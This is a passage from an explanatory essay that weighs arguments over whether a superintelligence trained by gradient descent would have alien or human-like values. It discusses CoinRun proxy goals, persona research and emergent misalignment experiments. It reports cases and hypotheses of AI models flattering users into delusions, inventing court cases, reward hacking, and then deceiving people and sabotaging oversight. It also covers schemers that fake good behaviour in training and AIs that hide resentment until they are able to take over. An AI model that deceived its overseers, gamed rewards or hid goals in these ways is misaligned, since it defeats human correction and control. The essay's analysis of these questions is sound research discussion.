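Human tastes are the main example. Energy was often scarce for our ancestors, and sweet or fatty foods were good sources of it. Our ancestors would have done best if they had judged each food by its nutritional value, but that would have required genes for a concept of health, for knowing which foods are healthy, and for connecting this knowledge to appetite. It was far easier for natural selection to connect the taste of sugar to pleasure, through a reward system that animals already had. So sweetness became a proxy for nutrition, which was itself only a proxy for passing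 on genes.

At the time, this made little visible difference, because someone who wanted nutrition and someone who wanted sweetness would both have eaten the berries. Soares says an observer would have thought the humans were eating sensibly, and that perhaps only their enthusiasm for honeycomb would have shown that they were after sweetness.

The difference became large once people could make their own food. They invented ice cream, and many now eat so much sweet and fatty food that it makes them ill. They also invented sucralose, a sweetener with no calories. Someone who wants sweetness rather than energy can enjoy it as much as sugar.

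Yudkowsky and Soares also tell a story about two aliens who try to predict what humans will want. One expects humans to care only about passing on their genes, and so to have sex only to have children. The other expects humans to have drives that used to go along with reproduction, such as liking tasty food and caring for loved ones, and to keep following these drives after they understand where they came from. *IABIED Book Review*, an essay about their book, points out that the second alien is right. People found out what natural selection favours and kept using contraception.

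The book's AI version of this is a chatbot called Mink, which a company trains to delight its users so that they keep paying. Mink ends up with drives that delighted users satisfy fairly well, as berries satisfy a taste for sweetness. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the zero-calorie version of a delighted user might be a puppet that produces strings of nonsense words, which happen to affect Mink as intense sweetness affects us. They chose nonsense because they think the link between what developers reward and what an AI comes to like could be too complicated for anyone to guess. Mink is an illustration, though, and is not evidence that a real chatbot would turn out this way.

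The sweetener is a weaker example than it looks. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* objects that natural selection favoured reproduction, not calories. In a rich country, a strong taste for sugar makes people obese, which harms their health and fertility, so a sweetener without calories may bring them closer to what natural selection favoured. People often choose sucralose because they know what sugar does to them, so they are partly using their knowledge to correct a proxy. Contraception is a clearer example, because it lets people satisfy the sex drive without the reproduction that the drive was a proxy for.

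### Bear fat with honey and salt

Yudkowsky also uses food to argue that nobody could predict such tastes in detail. Suppose an alien had studied human evolution closely and worked out that people would crave fat, sugar and salt. He says it might predict that people would love raw bear fat covered with honey and salt flakes, which fits those cravings at least as well as ice cream does, but it would not predict ice cream. Similarly, we could know a great deal about how developers trained an AI and still not know what it would do if it controlled the future.

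Liu (2025), in *I Ate Bear Fat to Prove a Point*, tested the alien's prediction. The example seems to assume that bear fat with honey and salt is unpleasant, and Liu wondered whether it was. According to the version on the forum LessWrong, *And it was surprisingly good*, Liu bought rendered bear fat, since raw fat might contain parasites, and served it to other bloggers at a writing event with honey, salt flakes, bread and crackers. Liu thought it tasted like the fat on a steak, only stronger and smoother, rated it 6 or 7 out of 10, and had some more.

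About ten people came to try it, and six of them filled in a survey. Three scored ice cream higher, two scored the bear fat higher, and one gave both 10 out of 10. Both averaged 8.5. Liu warned against reading much into this, because the respondents had chosen to try bear fat and had stayed afterwards, may have enjoyed the novelty, and were comparing a carefully prepared snack with their memory of ice cream. In a comment that is evidently his, Yudkowsky joked that his followers were determined to prove him wrong. He later asked why nobody was betting on it as a commercial product if it was so delicious. Liu answered that bears are wild animals and a steady supply of fat would be hard to get.

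Another commenter doubted that ice cream was so hard to predict. They argued that people were always going to mass-produce the foods that are easiest to mass-produce, such as milk from tame herbivores and sugar from plants. Large amounts of pure fat also make people feel sick, whereas the fat in cream is mixed with water and easier to digest. The commenter advised anyone who wants to predict tastes to put in the work. Others replied that ice cream is easy to explain once you know about it, but that to predict it, the aliens would have needed to know a lot about parasites, digestion and farm animals, and we probably know much less than that about a future superintelligence. The sceptical commenter agreed that ice cream in particular was harder to predict than cream and sugar.

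Liu concluded that Yudkowsky's argument still has some merit, because ice cream is what people actually make and sell, but that the aliens may have known more about us than he thought. This seems right, since the aliens correctly predicted the kind of food people would like, but not the particular food. If people eat little bear fat only because bears are too hard to farm, then people with more power over nature might eat more of it, and the aliens' prediction would become more accurate as people became more capable. Yudkowsky's argument requires the opposite for AI, that predictions of what it will like become less accurate as it becomes more capable.

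A rough prediction might still not be good enough. Someone might correctly predict that Mink would like responses that resemble human delight. But they would also want to know whether what Mink liked would include living people, and the aliens got that kind of detail wrong.

### Goals that look the same in training

*Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* criticizes the book for giving too few examples of this kind of failure in real systems. *IABIED Book Review* describes one that the book seems to omit. In 2022, researchers trained an AI to play a video game called CoinRun and rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the AI still ran to the end of the level and rarely got the coin.

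The essay takes two reasons for failures like this from *Risks from Learned Optimization*. During training, "go to the coin", "go to the end" and "go to a round thing" all earned the same reward, so the reward could not favour the goal the researchers wanted. Training also tends to favour simple goals, and a proxy is often simpler than the intended goal. CoinRun is good evidence that a trained system can learn a proxy and pursue it with some skill. It is much weaker evidence for the last two steps of the argument, because the AI did not invent anything new and running to the end of a level is not an alien goal.

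Language models provide some evidence too. Yudkowsky and Soares point to flattery, which earned models good ratings in training. Some models have flattered users so much that they encouraged their delusions. Soares finds it significant that the models seem able to identify the better response. If someone asks a model whether to tell a person with signs of psychosis to get some sleep or to tell him he is the chosen one, it recommends sleep. In a long conversation with such a person, it may still tell him he is the chosen one. Soares also mentions models that invent court cases when writing legal documents, even when the user has told them to say so if they don't have an answer. He guesses that pretraining left them with a drive to produce text like a real lawyer's, which would not contain the words "I don't know". He admits that nobody can look inside the model to check.

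Flattery has a simpler explanation, however. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that developers trained models to be enjoyable to use, so they got roughly what they rewarded. If so, the fault lay in the choice of reward, and a better reward might fix it. Soares accepts that the line between rewarding the wrong thing and learning the wrong thing is blurry. Flattery does show that a model can pick up a drive its developers did not want, but since humans flatter too, it is weak evidence that the drive will be alien.

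Soares thinks that models' good behaviour is very weak evidence of what they care about. He compares the theory that early humans cared about reproducing with the theory that they only had drives that happened to lead to it. Both theories predict that early humans would have plenty of children, so counting the children would not have helped anyone choose between them. In his view, good behaviour from today's AIs likewise fits both the theory that they care about the right things and the theory that they care about something else that overlaps with the right things in training. Only cases where the two theories make different predictions can help, and he thinks the failures are such cases.

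This is right about behaviour in training, but he applies it too widely. People now use language models in many situations their developers never thought of. The theory of overlapping drives predicts more trouble in those situations than the theory that models care about the right things does, so good behaviour there is some evidence for the second theory. We still cannot infer from it what a model would do with abilities it does not have yet.

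### Where training differs from evolution

The argument relies heavily on a comparison with evolution, which is weakest in two places: natural selection never involved testing organisms on new cases and correcting them, and early humans had no concept of genetic fitness to adopt as a goal.

AI developers can test how a model responds to something new and adjust its training before the real thing arrives, which nobody did for early humans with sweeteners or contraceptives. If developers put the coin in random places, the AI will learn to go to the coin. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano (2022) adds that no foreseeable way of building AI requires a drastic jump from low to high intelligence after training has ended. Developers can keep training a model as it gradually becomes more intelligent. If Christiano is right, new options will arrive a few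 at a time, and developers will have chances to notice when a proxy starts to diverge from what they want.

Soares doubts that correction works, saying that retraining a tangle of drives usually produces a different set of weird drives. His example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" after attempts to make it less "woke". That is only one case, and many other corrections seem to have worked. More generally, developers can only correct what they notice, and a capable AI with the wrong goal would have a reason to hide it, just as Gandhi would have a reason to refuse the pill. Nobody can safely rehearse the last stage, when an AI first becomes able to overpower the people testing it. Gradual training would make this stage less of a leap, but developers would still be relying on tests of weaker systems.

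Natural selection could not have given people the goal of spreading their genes, because nothing in their brains represented genes. Human drives were in place long before biologists worked out the idea. A language model, by contrast, is pretrained on human writing, so it has some grasp of honesty and helpfulness before developers start rewarding it for either. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that this makes such concepts more likely to shape what an AI wants. If so, the third step of the argument is less secure, because training might find the intended goal about as easily as a proxy.

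Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a model can have a concept without caring about it, as the case of flattery suggests. But they also say that training picks up whatever is easiest, and a concept the model already has is easier to use than one that training has to build. This makes the right goal available, but the model also has the concept of pleasing the user, and training may select that instead.

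The essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which *IABIED Book Review* discusses, raises a third difference. It argues that natural selection could change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent can adjust every parameter in a network. On this view, a person's upbringing is a better comparison than the evolution of the species. Adjusting every parameter probably does let developers shape behaviour much more precisely, but this helps only where the training examples show what the developers want, and the CoinRun examples did not. *IABIED Book Review* adds that training is a little like evolution when it uses a second model to predict raters' scores, because both work in two stages. Evolution built a reward system, which then guides what each person learns.

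### Breeding for good character

Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection, because people can deliberately shape an AI's training. He imagines breeding humans to be friendly and corrigible, which means willing to let the people responsible for them correct them and shut them down. He expects they would quite likely turn out that way, at least across the range of behaviour that humans now show. He thinks the breeding programme might fail only at a level far beyond present human abilities if the smartest of the friendly humans kept running it carefully. He calls this a "much more tentative conclusion" than Yudkowsky's, and he still thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will take control from humanity.

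*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* applies the idea to dogs. Breeders chose dogs' living conditions and which dogs had puppies, as AI developers choose the training texts and rewards. Compared with wolves, dogs have lower stress hormone levels and a strong hormonal response to human faces, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. The essay argues that gradient descent should do even better, because breeders have to wait for useful mutations and cannot put a concept such as "what humans want from a companion" into a dog's genome.

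The best reply is that breeders improve only what they check. Bulldogs and pugs have the faces their breeders wanted, but they also have trouble breathing. Natural selection similarly left tigers bright orange, a colour humans see at once, because the deer they hunt can't easily tell it from green. An AI might likewise be strange in ways its developers never thought to test. Breeders also start with an animal whose nature they know fairly well and can change only slowly, whereas a neural network starts from random numbers and could develop in many more ways.

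One can take this reply too far. Large neural networks usually cope well with new data, even though infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph and almost all of them are useless for predicting the next point. As *IABIED Book Review* explains, training favors simpler patterns that hold up on new cases, rather than choosing at random among everything that fits the examples. So the number of strange goals that fit the training does not by itself make a strange goal likely.

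But simplicity was also one of the explanations for the CoinRun result, since running to the end of the level was at least as simple as going to the coin. A preference for simple goals helps developers only if the goal they intend is the simplest one that fits what they reward. The breeding objection seems to depend mainly on this condition. If developers can choose examples and rewards for which caring about people is the simplest fit, Christiano's comparison is the better one. Nobody has shown that they can do this for a superintelligence, though the evolution of human tastes doesn't rule it out.

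### Odd tastes and bizarre ones

*Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* raises a different objection, that evolution did not produce very strange tastes. Humans like ice cream but not jet fuel. A commenter replied that this was backwards, since we call ice cream normal only because humans like it. The reviewer accepted this and argued instead that a love of ice cream is slightly surprising but not extraordinarily alien, given that our ancestors benefited from eating sweet berries. It would be alien if people devoted their lives to eating as much sugar as they could without dying. By this comparison, AIs might have weird preferences but not extremely bizarre ones.

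This is a reasonable lesson to draw from food, and it counts against examples like Mink's nonsense words. Yudkowsky and Soares could still reply that an AI's tastes do not have to be bizarre to be bad for us. People enjoy ice cream for a sweetness much like that of berries, but it need not contain any berries. If an AI liked something about people the way we like something about berries, it might prefer an improved version with no people in it.

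Soares makes a similar point with wolves. Humans found wolves useful and cared about them a little, but still bred them into dogs, which suited human preferences better. He expects that an AI with some concern for people would also change them to fit its other preferences. The essay on selective breeding raises the reverse worry, that superintelligent dogs might love their owners and still replace humanity with ideal owners who played with them more. In both cases the liking is mild and familiar, yet those who are liked could still lose everything. How much would be lost depends partly on how fragile human values are.

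However, people do not treat everything they like the way they treat sweet food. Most parents would not swap their child for a better-behaved one, even if they would enjoy the second child's company more, because they love that particular child. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves count love and friendship among the proxies that evolution produced, so at least some of those proxies are drives that an artificial substitute does not satisfy. We cannot tell from their argument whether an AI's concern for people would be more like a parent's love or more like a taste for sugar.

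## The case that a mind made from human writing will want human things

Language models grasp concepts such as honesty and kindness early, which weakens the comparison with evolution. Some researchers also see this as a reason to expect that a mind made from human writing will want human things.

Proponents argue that a model cannot predict what people write unless it learns to represent people, including what they care about. In their view, later training makes the model answer as one of the many kinds of character it can already portray. If that character is kind, its kindness comes from human writing, so training does not have to create it from nothing.

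### Characters and the Assistant

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, illustrates the first step with a story. A version of Anthropic's model Claude that had only been pretrained completed a text about Linda, who asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue a story like this sensibly, the model has to keep track of what each character wants and knows. The paper compares the model to an author who can write many characters, which it calls personas.

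Users meet a persona called the Assistant. Developers can get a rough version of it from a pretrained model by giving the model a transcript to continue. In one early case, researchers put fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question. Further training adds detail to the character. According to Marks and colleagues, each training example works like evidence about who the Assistant is, so training on an answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that answer. Other researchers had already discussed this idea for several years, and Marks and colleagues do not claim to have invented it.

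This view helps explain some odd behaviour. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary of the same work, mentions that Claude once said it would bring snacks to the company's staff in person, wearing a blazer and tie. When someone asked why humans crave sugar, Claude wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Developers had no obvious reason to train it to write these things, but it could have learned them from human writing, where most characters have ancestors and wear clothes.

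In another case, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants. They wrote the start of its reasoning for it, which said that it should be careful not to reveal its secret goal. Claude continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in its training had encouraged this goal. Claude had probably picked it up from human writing about AI, where making paperclips is a standard example of a goal an AI might have.

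Models' internal activity also provides evidence. Researchers can often find a direction in this activity that corresponds to a character trait, and can strengthen the trait by pushing the activity that way. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for such directions at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3, a model with 7 billion weights, and found that they appeared early and stayed stable. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers could detect emotions inside pretrained models as accurately as inside models with assistant training. Later training therefore seems to work largely with material from pretraining. But Marks and colleagues warn that this material may simply be easier for researchers to recognise than anything a model learns later.

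Joe Carlsmith, who also works at Anthropic, made the broader case in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* shortly before he joined. He accepts that a model can understand kindness without caring about it. But he points out that fairly basic training has produced assistants that behave in human-like ways and continue to, though not perfectly, in situations their training did not cover. He thinks people who treat each bizarre incident as a sign of alien motives should also take into account all the times nothing bizarre happens.

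In Carlsmith's view, models that misbehaved as of late 2025 mostly seemed to do so for reasons people can follow, such as finishing a task, being helpful or staying in operation. He had yet to see an especially worrying case of a model going rogue in pursuit of a strange goal, though he thought this could change fast. He still finds it plausible that models' underlying motives are quite alien. In a talk that December, he read out part of a model's reasoning about whether to cheat, which repeated the phrase "they parted illusions". He said it gave an impression of an alien mind, but that he was unsure how to interpret it.

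### Bad code and bad character

In the main experiment supporting the persona view, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for programming help, paired with answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because nobody had trained the model to be malicious in general.

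Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and tried to explain it. They tested models on 44 questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical, but not if it only expressed a wish for more power.

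Wang and colleagues found that the effect also occurs in subjects other than code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of these subjects made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and the subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect. Fine-tuning on the correct answers, as a control, did not cause misalignment. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money. They also cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and stayed coherent 99% of the time.

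To test whether the model had simply absorbed malice from thousands of bad examples, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward another model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. o3-mini had only a score to learn from and no bad answers to imitate, yet it still became misaligned in many of the subjects. If so little information can make a model generally bad, it probably already had some idea of a bad character. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

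Wang and colleagues then looked for this character inside GPT-4o. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into about 2.1 million features, and compared the features before and after fine-tuning. The feature with the most control over misalignment responded most strongly, in ordinary human writing, to quotations from morally questionable characters. They named it the "toxic persona". Amplifying it made the normal GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and suppressing it in misaligned models reduced the misalignment. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm.

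Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model about villains along with everybody else. Villains give bad advice, so fine-tuning the model on bad advice strengthens the villain's whole personality in it.

Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly say that this supports them, since training produced a drive that nobody asked for. But the model became a type of character familiar from films, not something alien, and it was easy to change back. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. With a similar amount of good health advice, 0.5% were. They caution that other kinds of misalignment may not be so easy to reverse.

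Later work suggests that the format of training text about villains affects whether a model misbehaves. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four models with public weights and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by amplifying single features. They traced these features to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on questions and answers generated from the content of these pages reliably made models misbehave, but fine-tuning on the pages themselves did not. This fits the persona view quite well, because a story about a villain is not evidence that the Assistant is a villain.

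*Story Imprinting* (2026) fits less well. Researchers fine-tuned models only on third-person stories about human characters, and the assistants still absorbed the characters' traits. Many of these traits were arbitrary quirks that don't belong to any familiar type of person, such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger. So models can pick up habits from human characters without settling on a coherent personality, and developers may find these habits harder to predict than the villain's.

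### When the user asks for bad code

Researchers also repeated the training on insecure code, but this time the user explicitly asked for the code to be insecure. Marks and colleagues report that the resulting model did not become broadly misaligned. They explain this with an analogy to raising a child. A child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, but one praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act. Similarly, a programmer who writes insecure code on request is following instructions, whereas one who does it unasked probably means harm.

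This is some of the best evidence for the persona view. The code was essentially the same in both cases, so if training only strengthened the habit of writing such code, we would not expect much difference in what the model says about ruling the world. The difference makes sense if training also affects what kind of character the model portrays.

The results for cheating are more mixed. In a preliminary study, Wang and colleagues looked at reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more likely to deceive people, make things up and sabotage oversight. But the one model they put through their main test for misalignment scored 0%, even though its toxic persona feature had become more active. Perhaps it had taken on the character of a cheat rather than a villain, since people who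 fake their results often lie about it but seldom want to rule the world. However, a suitable character is easy to think of after seeing the results. The persona view would be more convincing if its supporters regularly predicted such results.

If models generalise through human ideas of character, developers can use what they know about people to guess how training will turn out. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, which are easier to test for than a drive nobody has imagined. Developers could also give models better examples to learn from. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pretraining text led to a better-behaved assistant, and adding descriptions of malign AI led to a worse one.

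But human writing also contains HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and a human-like character might react badly to being an AI. Developers want the Assistant to be comfortable with shutdown, lacking a lasting memory and working alongside many copies of itself, and few fictional characters are like that. Carlsmith said in his talk that an AI's position would be "really messed up" for a human. Marks and colleagues worry that if the Assistant believes people have mistreated it, the model may portray it as resentful, and it may then sabotage its developers. Resentment is a human response to mistreatment, so a human-like model could still be dangerous.

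### The actress

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that a model becomes like the people it predicts. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar. She might become very good at acting drunk without getting drunk herself. If she did get drunk, she might confuse one person with another and her predictions would get worse, so any training that improved her predictions would keep her sober. Similarly, a model can predict what an angry person will write without being angry.

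People often predict each other's anger by getting a little angry themselves, but Yudkowsky and Soares think this works only because human brains are so alike. A language model starts out nothing like a human and has to learn to predict a huge variety of people. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a model trained only on the kindest things people have ever written would merely be imitating kindness.

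The comparison with an actress shows that portraying a character is different from being one. But we know that an actress has wants unrelated to her part and will stop acting when the play ends. It is not clear that either is true of a language model. The risk to people depends on whether anything behind the performance has a reason to stop it, because a performance of kindness that never stopped, even in a superintelligence, would protect people as well as real kindness would, whether or not the machine felt anything.

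Marks and colleagues describe several views on whether a model has goals apart from those of the Assistant, the character it plays. At one extreme, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off to pursue its own goals. At the other, the model is like an operating system on which the Assistant runs, and has no goals itself, so the only goals to worry about would be the Assistant's.

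The evidence is inconclusive. When researchers left out the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 treated a request for a poem about cats as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file. Marks and colleagues take such results as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view, because in typical cases they see no sign of coherent goals outside conversations.

In a less typical case, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who was tossing a coin to decide between a harmless task and a harmful one, cut off just before the result. The model continued the message 88% of the time with the result that led to the harmless task, and 1% of the time with the other result. Over many variants of this test, the version with only pretraining typically gave the two results about equal odds. So the model does more than neutrally predict what users write. But the preference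 it showed was the one the Assistant has in conversation, not an alien preference that the Assistant had been hiding.

The work on emergent misalignment also bears on the actress analogy. The feature that represents villains in other people's writing can change how the model itself behaves, so predicting a character and acting as one seem to use some of the same machinery. They are therefore less separate than knowing about drunkenness and being drunk, though this does not rule out the model having further goals behind the character.

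Yudkowsky and Soares give a second reply in *If AIs are trained on human data*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that human data makes an AI more likely to care about human concepts, but say that "this doesn't help much". A million monkeys with typewriters are astronomically more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* than the complete works of Shakespeare, but they still won't produce the first act. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI might have some drives loosely connected with love or friendship, but that caring about people in exactly the right way is a very small target.

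Monkeys typing at random are a poor comparison for training, because developers correct a model again and again, and it already has the concepts they want it to use. A better reason to worry is that fairly human values may not be enough if slightly wrong values become disastrous once a superintelligence pursues them as hard as it can. Carlsmith accepts something like this for an AI that pursues long-term goals of its own. He thinks developers should instead build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and that such AIs could be safe even if their motives were somewhat strange.

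### More reinforcement learning

Later training might remove some of what a model gets from human writing. Reinforcement learning can produce skilled, goal-directed behaviour without human examples, as it did in programs that taught themselves chess and Go. If developers use enough of it on a language model, the model might develop drives that do not come from a human character. Marks and colleagues expect more of this training to give such drives more opportunities to develop. But they report that developers greatly increased it in 2025 without the persona view becoming noticeably worse at predicting what assistants do.

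Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and tested how well various models could predict them. Pretrained models did better than versions with further training in almost every comparison. Training for step-by-step reasoning made predictions worse by an average of 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect. But the decline from training models to follow instructions grew over successive generations of Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

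This is evidence that later training makes models less like people, but not that it makes their values less human. The experiments included people's mistakes, such as one participant's judgment that "seaplane" was not an English word. A model could become worse at predicting such mistakes without becoming less kind. Binz and colleagues also tested a model that other training had made better at predicting what people do, even in experiments it had not seen. So the effect of further training seems to depend on what developers train for.

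*PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found that reinforcement learning scored by automatic checks makes a model's performance steadier whatever character a prompt tells it to play, but makes it less convincing in the part, for example as a kindergartener. This could mean that the model's links to human characters have weakened, or only that the Assistant character has become harder to displace. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that most models chose goals differently from people when they could decide what to learn, and that telling them to act like human participants made little difference. But the goals were limited to a learning exercise, and the study did not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

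*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, a forum post, argues that reinforcement learning does more than select a persona, because enough of it can make a model's written reasoning harder for people to read. The passage about parted illusions may be an example. Unreadable reasoning does not mean that a model has inhuman goals, but it would make such goals harder to notice.

Another forum post, *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, accepts the persona view for present models but argues that it will fail for superintelligence. If a friendly robot wants to make coffee and a baby is in the way, human writing gives it a good idea of what a kind person would do. But no human writing shows how a kind superintelligence behaves, because there has never been one. A superintelligence would have to decide about things people have no concepts for, so its values would have to grow to cover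 them. The post argues that they would grow in the wrong direction, because the model would become superintelligent by solving huge numbers of maths and programming problems for rewards, and people would not choose to grow up that way.

One commenter pointed out that humans who made themselves superintelligent would have no example to follow either. Another expected a model to keep the motives that training had strengthened all along, since it would not suddenly have to guess how a superintelligence behaves. This commenter worried more about a character that had learned from human writing about slave revolts and hid its resentment until it was powerful enough to act on it.

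## The case that its values are unknown rather than alien

Human evolution suggests that a trained mind may end up with odd tastes, while the behaviour of language models suggests that a mind trained on human writing may end up with fairly human ones. Neither kind of evidence comes from a superintelligence, so we do not know what one would want. That uncertainty is not itself evidence that its values would be alien, so people who draw that conclusion need separate evidence for it.

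*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares forecast alien values without the necessary evidence or a testable theory. If this objection is right, it removes a reason to expect alien values but gives no reason to expect human ones.

### Counting goals

One way to forecast a superintelligence's values without knowing them is to count the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* argues that if there are many more Xs than Ys to draw from, we are much more likely to get an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. A superintelligence could have any of a vast number of goals, and only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with human survival. So unless training strongly favours that fraction, the superintelligence's goals will probably be incompatible with human survival.

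Judging by the number of possibilities is sometimes sensible. If you have to guess whether a stranger speaks Hungarian, and you know only that the world has about 7,000 languages, you should guess that he doesn't. But if you meet him in Budapest, the number of languages hardly matters, because you know something about how he came to be there. People who expect an AI to have human values think its training on human writing is similar evidence.

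In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (AI Optimists, 2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject the counting argument altogether. They attack a version about schemers, AIs that behave well in training only because they plan to pursue other goals later. Carlsmith wrote in a report on scheming that an AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since it would fake good behaviour to serve that goal. In this sense there are "more" schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

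Belrose and Pope use the same reasoning to reach a conclusion that is known to be false. A network that learns to add two four-digit numbers faces 100 million possible questions, each with 19,999 possible answers, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100,000,000 ways of matching answers to questions. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on only 992 of the questions. Almost every way of getting those 992 right gives nonsense for the rest, so by this reasoning the network should memorise its examples and learn nothing about addition. In practice, networks trained like this also do well on questions they haven't seen.

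Ordinary training avoids bad solutions even though they are plentiful and often close to good ones. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found some by rewarding networks for failing on new cases. These networks were nearly perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on others, and their weights were often close to those of networks that worked well. Larger networks can represent even more bad solutions, yet they usually do better on new cases than small ones.

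A reader objected that engineers spent years finding methods that avoid memorisation, and nobody has done the same for scheming. This is a fair reason not to be complacent, but it does not support the counting argument. If the right methods can make a network avoid nearly all of the available solutions, the number of solutions is not a good guide to what training will produce.

The addition example is also limited, because the new questions were of the same kind as the old ones and had definite right answers. In the CoinRun experiment, the AI handled new levels well but still ran to the wrong place. So we can conclude that counting is unreliable, but not that training will give an AI the goal its developers intended.

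### Why counting needs a measure

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that possible outcomes should get equal probabilities if there is no reason to favour any of them. The trouble is that the answer depends on how someone divides up the outcomes:

- If the outcomes are "human-like values" and "values that are not human-like", equal odds give human-like values a probability of 1/2.
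- If someone lists human-like values alongside nine named alternatives, such as making paperclips, making cubes and calculating digits of pi, equal odds give human-like values 1/10.
- If someone keeps those nine alternatives but divides human-like values into ninety varieties, equal odds give the human-like varieties 90/99, or about 0.91 in total.

The machine is the same in all three cases, and only the list is different. To get a probability from a list of possibilities, one also needs a measure, which is a rule for how much weight each possibility receives:

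P(human-like) = total weight of human-like goals ÷ total weight of all goals

Counting possible goals gives each one the same weight. If there are infinitely many, this cannot work, because equal weights would add up to either zero or infinity. Some goals have to get more weight than others, and for an AI, the process that builds it determines which.

People manufacture coins and dice to have equal odds, which makes such odds seem natural. A falling die can turn to any angle, so someone who applied the principle of indifference to angles would expect it to come to rest on a corner quite often. It almost never does, because gravity tips it onto a face.

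A more careful version of the counting argument gives more weight to simpler goals. For example, a goal that takes L bits to describe might get a weight of 2 to the power of −L, so each extra bit halves its weight. Making paperclips would then get far more weight than human values, which take much longer to describe. Belrose and Pope reply that "simple" is ambiguous. The length of a description depends on the language used, and goals with shorter descriptions are more likely only if the language gives likely goals short descriptions. A model that already has a concept of kindness from human writing might need only a small change to adopt it as a goal, even though a programmer would need thousands of pages to define it.

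They also doubt that an AI has goals to count. On the view they call goal realism, an AI has something like a slot that holds its goal, and the rest of its mind works to achieve whatever is in the slot. They think a real network is more likely to learn many habits, triggered by different situations, and that talk of its goal only sums up its behaviour. In their example, a hospital system uses one language model to propose many plans for operations and a second model to estimate how likely each plan is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, then picks the plan with the lowest estimate. One could say that the system's goal is to avoid lawsuits. But they think that if it considered more and more plans, it would end up telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It would not blackmail the managers into cancelling surgery, because the second model learned from ordinary medical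 records, and nothing in that training would lead it to give blackmail an especially good score.

Belrose and Pope make a similar point in reply to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that natural selection could not have made frogs aim at flies rather than at little black dots, since a frog aiming at either would get the same meals. They reply that there is no precise fact about what the frog is aiming at. Evolution only had to make it snap at the right moments in the situations it was likely to meet. They think AI training likewise only has to produce the right behavior in likely situations, which is much easier than giving the AI a precise goal.

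This works as long as the situations stay familiar. If someone filled the frog's pond with floating black pellets, it would matter a great deal whether the frog snapped at flies or dots, whatever we said about its goals. A superintelligence could itself create situations unlike any in its training. So even if we give up the idea of a goal slot, we still have to ask what the machine would do in them.

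Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he puts more trust in a looser version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so people should take the possibility seriously unless they can explain why training would avoid them. Belrose and Pope answer that one could have said the same about memorisation. But the looser version doesn't put a number on the probability, so it needs much less support. The number of possible strange goals justifies checking for them without showing that they are 99% likely.

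### What we can still predict

Bostrom describes three ways we might still predict some of what a machine will do without knowing its final goals.

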